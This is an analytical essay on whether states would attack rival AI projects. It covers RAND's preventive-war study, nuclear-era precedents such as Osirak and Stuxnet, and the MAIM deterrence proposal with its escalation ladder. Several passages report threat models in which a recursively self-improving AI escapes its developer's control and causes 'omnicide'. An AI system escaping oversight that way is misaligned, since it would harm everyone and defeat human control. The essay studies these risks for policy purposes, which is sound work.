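A state that can keep up has little need to attack. China could steal model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI system. Delaney thinks that if it could keep doing this deep into a period of rapid improvement, the United States might never gain a large lead. He thinks theft might not work, though, because China has less compute and so might fall behind even with identical models. He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

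Bargaining looks more promising in Katzke and Futerman's account than it did in the simple model of a rising and a declining state. They think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their reason is that even the winner of a race to superintelligence is exposed to war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

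If they are right, a government frightened enough to attack should also be willing to accept limits on its own AI. Delaney expects that China would accept such limits if the United States slowed down in return. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on a Substack about the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

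A declared bid makes that kind of bargain harder to reach. A trust dilemma has a peaceful solution only while each side believes the other might hold back, and a state that announces a race for dominance gives its rival good reason to think it won't. The announcement might be bluster, and the bidder might welcome an offer, but someone has to make one before the rival decides it can't wait any longer.

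### Could leaders bear the cost?

Katzke and Futerman accept that full American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the project succeed. Their case for attack depends on the attacker's hope of keeping the retaliation limited. Full retaliation would not be certain, because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, and an adversary might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

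Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through assassinations and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. He thinks the most severe attacks are much less likely than the mildest. China would probably start with the milder measures, which would show the United States how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

The strongest objection is that leaders can't be sure the other side will see a limited attack as limited. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. AI infrastructure also supports the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack as much broader than the attacker intended. Cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, but a physical strike on another great power's civilian AI projects would be far outside current norms. Norms can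 change quickly, though, and Delaney observes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. He also thinks such strikes would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

A further difficulty for the attacker is that the mild attacks, whose consequences it could most easily accept, may achieve little, while the severe ones that would stop the project for years are the most likely to start a war. The argument works only if at least one attack is effective enough and has consequences the attacker would accept, and supporters can't assume that such an attack exists.

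### How likely an attack is

The most systematic attempt to weigh these considerations is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They built a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They examined what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, but took no view on whether it would. RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The AI company executive Jack Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

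The risk of attack depends partly on the kind of power shift leaders expect. The authors find the odds highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Clark explains, because leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

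The decision to attack also depends on how effective an attack would be. A project that relies on a few enormous datacentres has only a few vital targets, so the study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant datacentres if ever larger computing facilities turn out to be the way to AGI.

Attacking also carries risks for the attacker, and the main one is escalation. A general war could bring about the ruin that the attacker wanted to avoid.

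The remaining variable is how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes both armed conflict and excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger. A declared bid affects this variable most directly.

Leaders would have to hold an unusual combination of beliefs before they would attack, or "roll the iron dice" in the study's phrase. They would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and believe that force could prevent that shift without setting off a general war. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

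They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows roughly what its system can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess. Another is that AGI might make an attack cheaper and more effective. A commentary published by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, says that a country that could defeat everyone else might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals got AGI too, although it acknowledges that nuclear weapons complicate the plan.

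This finding suggests that if a declared bid succeeds, the leader might be more likely to attack than its rival. Much of the debate concerns the opposite risk, that a frightened rival will attack the leader. The two risks are connected, because a rival that foresees an attack by the leader has one more reason to act early.

Delaney puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he thinks it is 60 per cent likely to take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he puts a 60 per cent chance on the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

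His figure for the United States backing down reflects a guess about American politics. He thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that both countries could gain a great deal from a negotiated slowdown. But hawks might prevail because giving in would look weak, American developers might keep working in hardened sites, and Washington might dismiss Chinese threats because so many earlier "final warnings" were followed by little action.

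The first two numbers alone imply a 42 per cent chance of a damaging Chinese attack, which seems to conflict with the RAND finding that war is unlikely. Part of the difference is that Delaney includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which might never lead to a war. The rest is probably disagreement. His estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them have a large effect on the final figure, which would be 15 per cent if each number were ten percentage points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and the paper that proposed MAIM at the high end.

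### Why belief matters more than truth

Leaders deciding whether to prevent a shift in power can't measure it before it happens, so they have to rely on their expectations. This is why the RAND result depends on what they believe AGI will do. Mueller pointed out, and Patell and Guest agree, that a mistaken belief gives leaders the same motive as a correct one. Leaders might equally ignore a project that was about to succeed.

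Clark notes that advisers who teach government leaders how powerful AI might become could also make them more willing to attack. But keeping leaders ignorant is hardly a good alternative, because a government that first understood the stakes during a crisis might have very little time to think.

The incentive to sabotage is also a problem for anyone who favours a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. If so, China and Russia would have a strong reason to stop an American project.

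They say a racing state could avoid a significant risk of war if its adversaries didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, if it kept the project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. A public declaration makes the first two much less likely. The third remains possible, but only in a close race, where the declaring state can't be sure of winning.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes both that AI superiority would be decisive and that rivals would let someone else achieve it. As the paper makes clear, the argument doesn't establish that superiority would be decisive. It also doesn't show that an attack would follow, because a rational state that feared for its survival might decide that attacking a nuclear power was the greater danger.

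### Evidence from exercises

Since no government has faced this decision, some researchers have asked people to role-play it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots, from a RAND series of exercises about the day after AGI arrives. Participants recommended responses for the US government. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes.

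The result fits the RAND study's account of how beliefs drive decisions. It also suggests that a government might respond very differently depending on which advisers were present and what they meant by AGI.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

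Games like these can show which beliefs push people towards force and turn up reactions that planners had not thought of, but they can't show how often a real government would attack. The designers decide that transformative AI is possible and roughly how it develops, so they assume some of the argument's premises before play begins. Players who order a strike also don't face real retaliation.

### Whether any government holds the necessary beliefs

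Official language in the United States supports only part of the argument. Trump's winner-take-all slogan does not amount to a belief that AGI is close, that China would use it to destroy American independence and that a strike would be worth the risk.

Some people outside government have gone further. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of how AGI might affect competition with China. It suggested that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese datacentres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the recommendation as widely criticised. Chinese officials may well have noticed the proposal, but it isn't evidence of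 US policy.

The public evidence suggests that China, by contrast, is not racing for AGI. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a LessWrong post, describes this as the prevailing expert view. China's AI+ plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence in 2025 of an AGI effort directed from the top, and Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, reached similar conclusions in February 2026. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, because it can mean "general-purpose AI".

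If Chinese leaders expect AI to matter mainly through gradual adoption, they hold the kind of belief that the RAND study associates with a lower risk of attack. But even if China isn't racing for AI superiority, its leaders might still worry about an American race, because a government that sees no prospect of winning could still fear the country that wins.

Chinese military writers also seem to take the subject more seriously than the civilian plans suggest. The LessWrong post introduces a translated article on AGI and warfare from *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' interpretations of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, which consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If officers still think that way, they might regard a company's plan to build superintelligence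 as an American government bid, whatever Washington had declared. It is hard to tell from outside how widely they share that view, and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no visibility into China's defence sector, where officials would presumably plan any attack.

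## Earlier attempts to stop a rival's weapons programme

Outsiders can't see much of China's defence planning, but other governments have opened many of their files from the nuclear age. Their leaders often believed that a rival's bomb would be a disaster. Several seriously discussed attacking before the rival could finish it, but more often than not they held back.

### Preventive war on the Soviet Union

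From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people in the West wanted to use that monopoly before it ended. The most famous was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him as a precedent for the fears behind MAIM and write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell usually argued instead that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and he was prepared to see the threat carried out.

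The United States never attacked the Soviet nuclear programme, partly because an attack probably wouldn't have worked. The American stockpile was small in the first years after the war, and Soviet armies were within reach of Western Europe. In NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of 1950, President Truman's advisers rejected a surprise attack because they doubted it would make the Soviet Union surrender and thought many Americans would find it repugnant. The United States also had less time than it expected, since the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans still called for strikes in the 1950s, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

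### Why the United States let China test

President Kennedy came closer to acting against China. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test would probably be the "most significant and worst event" of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs his administration's response from declassified documents. According to the head of the US arms control agency, Kennedy would think out loud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed all this as talk, but the CIA studied dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams into China, and in December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many sorties that the Chiefs also suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

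The case for attacking China's nuclear programme weakened when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined it closely. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future. American forces could hit China, but China could not hit the United States, so he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious. He thought the main danger was political, because China's neighbours might become more willing to accommodate it.

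In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He concluded that an American air raid would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan's air force couldn't destroy them alone, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help. The United States had no suitable agents in China. A team of 100 Taiwanese commandos might do great damage to one plant without destroying it, but hitting several at once would be much harder. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

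Johnson also warned that the Americans might not know about all the relevant targets, and he was right. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule, had produced satisfactory bomb fuel by mid-January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou untouched. In August the analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before China tested a uranium bomb, they expected a test some time in the next six to eight months.

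On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson approved his senior advisers' recommendation, made that day, to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for another reason, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower, which effectively ended the discussion.

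Burr and Richelson give most weight to Johnson's determination to avoid a war with China while he was also trying to limit the conflict in Vietnam. He was weeks from an election and running as the peace candidate, though they can't say how much that mattered. They can't say what Kennedy would have done either, because he died before Robert Johnson finished the study of an attack and probably never read the earlier one.

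American leaders clearly believed that the technology was close, which is the first of the five beliefs that an attack on an AI project would require. But they no longer believed that it would be decisive, and they thought war would be too damaging. Careful analysis helped to calm them, which is a counterexample to Jack Clark's worry that educating leaders about AI might make them readier to attack. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. China did not attack its neighbours as Kennedy had feared, although American officials in 1964 could not have been sure of that.

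### What Israel achieved at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that the result would have been another Holocaust. Begin seems to have held every belief that the argument for attack requires, and the target was a single site in a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

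The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says that governments almost universally condemned the raid at first, but that it later came to be seen as proof that force could stop a weapons programme with few bad consequences. Opinion shifted again as researchers studied Iraqi records that American forces had captured after the 2003 invasion.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

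Israel had some grounds for suspicion. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq intended to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq would need that know-how if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside international inspection. Osirak was therefore a step towards a weapons option, and Israel's attack on it prompted Iraq to start a weapons programme.

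Defenders of the raid can argue that it still delayed Iraq by forcing it onto a slower route. France, Iraq's critical supplier, refused to help its nuclear programme after the attack. Critics reply that Saddam cared more about the bomb afterwards. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes the view that the raid may even have accelerated the programme, because Saddam committed more resources to it and hid it from the outside world. Both effects were probably real, but nobody can know which was larger. Concealment also protected some of Iraq's nuclear sites from American bombing in 1991, because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

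Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country with only a rudimentary programme may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is partway to producing its own bomb fuel might give up, or might try harder in order to deter another attack. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to complete a weapon. If AI projects are similar, a strike on a leading American laboratory would resemble an attack on an advanced programme, because most of the staff would still know how to do the work.

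### Patterns across the cases

A few famous cases can support almost any conclusion, so Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known instance since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a use of force as an attack only if a government authorised it and meant it to delay a nuclear weapons programme. They then studied why states attack and what the attacks achieve.

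*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that, in cases up to 2000, states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, when they had previously fought the target, when the target was highly authoritarian, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimate for previous violent conflict was almost three times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for a different technology.

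More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking. Governments that feel threatened enough are willing to accept serious consequences. This seems to contradict the Chinese case, and Fuhrmann writes in his own chapter that the United States decided against attacking China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences it expected. The difference may arise because the statistical study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. A sense of threat may be enough to make a government draw up plans, while the likely consequences matter more when it decides whether to carry them out.

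Other governments came close to attacking nuclear facilities. According to Fuhrmann, Indian leaders wanted to destroy Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant at several points in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike but cancelled it at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but the US government was not interested. Egypt planned in 1967 to destroy Israel's Dimona facility.

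*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. All other attacks came during wars or continuing hostilities. Dividing two by the number of times governments are known to have considered a peacetime strike would give a falsely precise rate of attack, because historians learn about secret deliberations only when someone talks or the files open. Kennedy's interest in attacking China, for example, became publicly documented only in 1988. Other governments may have considered strikes that remain secret, so the true rate is probably lower than the known cases suggest.

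Their second study covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian heavy water plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme, and set production back by a few months. These are rough patterns at best, because there are so few cases and several involve the same country.

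The study also found that strikes have worked best when the attacker moved long before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law. The same problem applies to AI. A government that attacked an AI project early would have little evidence that the project would succeed. If it waited for better evidence, it would face a more advanced programme that could recover faster.

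### Iran as a test

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They also doubted an attack would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, had kept at least one enrichment plant secret until 2009, and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

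The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, so Iranian engineers could easily have blamed faulty parts. Iran apparently had to replace around 1,000 centrifuges. Obama administration officials estimated that the worm delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that enrichment soon recovered and thought it had made little difference. This kind of covert attack becomes less effective once the victim knows about it, because engineers start checking for sabotage.

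Governments have gone after scientists as well as equipment. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back weapons programmes, targeting nine national nuclear programmes in all. They warn that this may provoke a backlash because its legality and morality are doubtful.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The 2012 forecast had been wrong about the likelihood of a strike, but its underlying theory did better, because Israel and Iran had a history of violent conflict by then, having fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. A commentary in Lawfare calls the American strikes the first on operating nuclear facilities, but that depends on whether the Norwegian plant, which was working when the Allies attacked it, counts as one.

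President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main sites, but Reuters reported that day that the more common view among experts was that bombing can delay a nuclear programme but can't end a determined one. The first estimates differed widely. In late June 2025 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. A few days later, in early July, the Pentagon estimated that the programme had been set back one to two years. Inspectors also lost track of uranium that Iran had already enriched close to weapons grade. Lawfare's commentary credits the operation with setting Iran back and appearing to stabilise the conflict. But an attacker that loses track of the most dangerous material can't know how much time it has gained.

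### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Governments ran nearly all the nuclear programmes they were trying to protect, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI projects. The Norwegian heavy water plant is a partial precedent because it belonged to a company, Norsk Hydro, but Germany had occupied Norway and was taking the heavy water. An attacker today would strike a business with customers, investors and datacentres in several countries, some of which might not be involved in the dispute. The attacker would also have to guess how closely the company was working with its government.

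Civilian use has not protected nuclear facilities well. Osirak was attacked even though it was formally a civilian reactor under IAEA inspection. During the Iran–Iraq War, Iraq repeatedly bombed the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which West German companies were helping Iran to build. Fuhrmann describes those raids as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets, so they are weak evidence that Iraq wanted to stop an Iranian bomb.

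The same caution applies to datacentres hit in wartime. A large datacentre may host bank records, government services and military software alongside AI, and an attacker might want to disrupt any of them. A strike should count as an attempt to stop AI development only if there is evidence of that intent beyond the damage, such as a statement by the attacker or a choice of targets that made sense only as an attack on AI training. Without such evidence, it is better classed with earlier wartime attacks on infrastructure.

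Nuclear programmes have usually had bottlenecks, because only a few specialised plants can make bomb fuel. Iraq and Syria each had one main site when Israel attacked. AI companies can spread work across many datacentres and store copies of a trained model elsewhere, so destroying the computers that trained it may not destroy the model. The nuclear comparison would be closer if the largest training runs still depended on a few very large sites.

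The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that the leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons. Israel's targets in 1981 and 2007 did not, and they were also much weaker than Israel. There are few past attacks on nuclear-armed states to learn from. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities during their border fighting in 1969, five years after China's first test, but Burr and Richelson say it is still unclear whether it meant to act. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed far from it. In 1964 the United States decided against bombing China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons and couldn't reach American territory. A Chinese or Russian leader who bombed an American AI project would be attacking a country with thousands of warheads.

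## Mutual assured AI malfunction, the 2025 proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can sabotage each other's AI projects by quieter means than bombing, and that once every major power understands this, none will risk a bid for dominance. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. They call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

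MAIM is the first part of a broader plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states, and to compete with each other in chipmaking, drones and the ordinary use of AI. MAIM is meant to stop only the projects that could give one state a strategic monopoly or escape everyone's control.

### A prediction and a recommendation

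Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will disable any serious bid for AI dominance. They conclude that MAIM is the "default regime" and arises without a treaty. They also recommend that governments make the regime explicit and maintain it, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear deterrence.

The recommendation could be unwise even if the prediction is right, for instance if publicising the threat made someone more likely to carry it out. If this kind of deterrent doesn't exist yet, states might still do well to build it.

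*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about how far mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. It states in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, in the executive summary that "we are already approaching" such a dynamic, and in an appendix that it "may soon exist". One way to reconcile these statements is to separate vulnerability from deterrence. Large datacentres are vulnerable today whether or not leaders realise it, but deterrence also requires leaders to know that their project is vulnerable and to expect a rival to exploit this. The paper accepts that states must "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

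There is little public sign of that recognition. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, summarised the paper in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A reader commented, citing the writer Robert Wright, that if current projections about AI are right, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The reader wondered whether adversaries were holding back because they expected to gain more from spying, whether they didn't believe the projections, or whether they were sabotaging projects without anyone noticing.

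*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post that presented the paper, drew a complaint from the reader who promoted it to the site's curated list. The reader commented that the post kept describing things its authors wanted to happen as inevitable, which looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is fair, although deterrence is unusual because a threat does become more real when everyone believes in it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, separated prediction from recommendation more clearly. It described an impulse to sabotage that states would probably feel anyway, and argued that the right stabilising measures could redirect that impulse into deterrence.

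Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who studied MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they suggest that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, while hoping that nobody will use it.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with a state that tries to reach superintelligence through intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its developer copies 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

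Rivals are in danger whether the developer keeps control of the resulting AI or loses it. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would likely lead to a loss of control, and that competition would make leaders more reckless. A government that feared defeat might accept a risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

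A third possibility is that the developer stays in control and the system is useful but not decisive. Anyone who shares Fearon's doubts about AI and nuclear weapons would consider this the most likely result, and it gives a rival much less reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that AI projects are easier to disable than to defend. They say no one can currently protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The operator would have to cool an enormous supercomputer underground, and would struggle to enlarge it if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees could still attack it, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. The rival could also threaten something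 else the state valued instead of attacking the datacentre.

Under MAIM, a state considering a bid for AI superiority should expect rivals to sabotage its expensive project, and so decide not to start. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Threatening assets unrelated to AI is deterrence by punishment, because it adds harm beyond the failure of the project. MAIM relies mainly on denial and keeps punishment in reserve.

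The conclusion depends on sabotage being effective enough to change the developer's plans. Critics dispute this, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

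### The outcome tree

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an alternative to three existing strategies. They reject a hands-off policy, with no government limits on AI developers or chip sales, because it would help terrorists and rival states. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

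*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly argues against the monopoly strategy, in which one project tries to get so far ahead that it controls advanced AI. Its example is the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024, and it lays out that project's possible results in a tree diagram.

The tree begins when the United States launches the project. If China sabotages it, the two countries escalate. If it doesn't, one country pulls ahead and either keeps control of its recursion or loses it. Losing control leads to "omnicide", the death of everyone, no matter which country was ahead. A leader that keeps control and builds a superweapon overpowers the other country. On one further path, the United States leads and stays in control but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, but China regards the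 attempt as a severe provocation, and the two countries escalate.

Only one of these paths gives the United States the victory it wanted. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical outcome and omnicide as the worst foreseeable one. It doesn't assign probabilities to the paths, so the number of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

The tree also leaves out some important possibilities. China might damage the project, and the United States might then back down and negotiate. Delaney considers this more likely than not if China acts. A victorious United States might also share the benefits with China instead of crushing it, as Amodei hopes. A supporter of the American project would want a second tree, in which the United States abstains and China goes ahead. Under the 2025 proposal, the United States could respond by sabotaging the Chinese project.

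*Superintelligence Strategy* also raises a more practical objection to the monopoly strategy. It describes the government sending chips to a compound in the American desert, staffed by leading researchers. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and a large fraction of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because so much of the field's talent is. China would not "sit idle" while the work went on. The commission had asked for contracts with companies, which could leave the work more dispersed, but that wouldn't hide the purpose of a programme that Congress had openly funded.

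### The escalation ladder

If a state makes a bid, its rivals can respond in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange these responses in an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Rung | What the rival does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project, its staff and its facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the work or steals the trained model |
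| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts datacentres or their power supply by cyber means |
| Physical attack | Strikes datacentres or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many datacentres or threatens assets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival will start with milder steps and escalate only if those fail. It calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary" but includes them as an option because some leaders may decide that letting another country risk dominating or destroying the world is worse than attacking.

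Stealing a model doesn't quite fit the category of covert sabotage, because it doesn't stop the developer's work and may speed up the thief's. It could make it less likely that one country gains a monopoly, but more likely that somebody loses control of an AI system.

The ladder lists the steps a rival might take, but not which developments in AI would justify each one. The proposal classes defining these thresholds among the "wicked" problems of AI policy, meaning problems with no clear boundaries or final solution. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the approach assumes that there is some level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time.

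That essay also recalls a 2023 proposal to use force against datacentres. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should agree to a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. He wanted force to back up an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of force works before any agreement exists and may help to produce one.

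### Keeping the standoff stable

The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are meant to prevent accidental escalation and limit the damage if a rival does attack. The first is a shared understanding of the escalation ladder. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers mapped the steps towards a launch so that neither side would misread the other. AI powers would similarly make clear which responses they considered proportionate, so that the victim of a cyberattack on a training run would not mistake it for the start of a general war. Each side's readiness to attack would have to be common knowledge.

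Deterrence requires rivals to recognize the threat, which is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts it as an advantage that some cyberattacks leave few signs and that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government could announce in general that it was willing to sabotage dangerous projects and still conceal each operation, though the victim would then have to guess which failures were deliberate.

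Remote datacentres would keep attacks away from cities, just as the superpowers placed missile silos far from large populations. Fewer people would die in an attack, so the victim might feel less pressure to retaliate, but a leader might also find the attack easier to order.

**A ban on fortification** is a stranger request, since governments normally protect valuable assets. Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings that nobody will harden giant datacentres against attack, because even a rumour of hardening could convince a rival that it was running out of time. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because each feared that an opponent who felt safe from retaliation might strike first. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

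*Superintelligence Strategy* advises AI companies to protect their models from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but considers it implausible that they could keep out the most capable governments. Trying to do so could take years, and it would alarm China and drive away foreign researchers. The paper estimates that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. A government that followed this advice would deliberately leave one of its most valuable industries exposed to a rival, and it would need a lot of confidence that the rival was doing the same.

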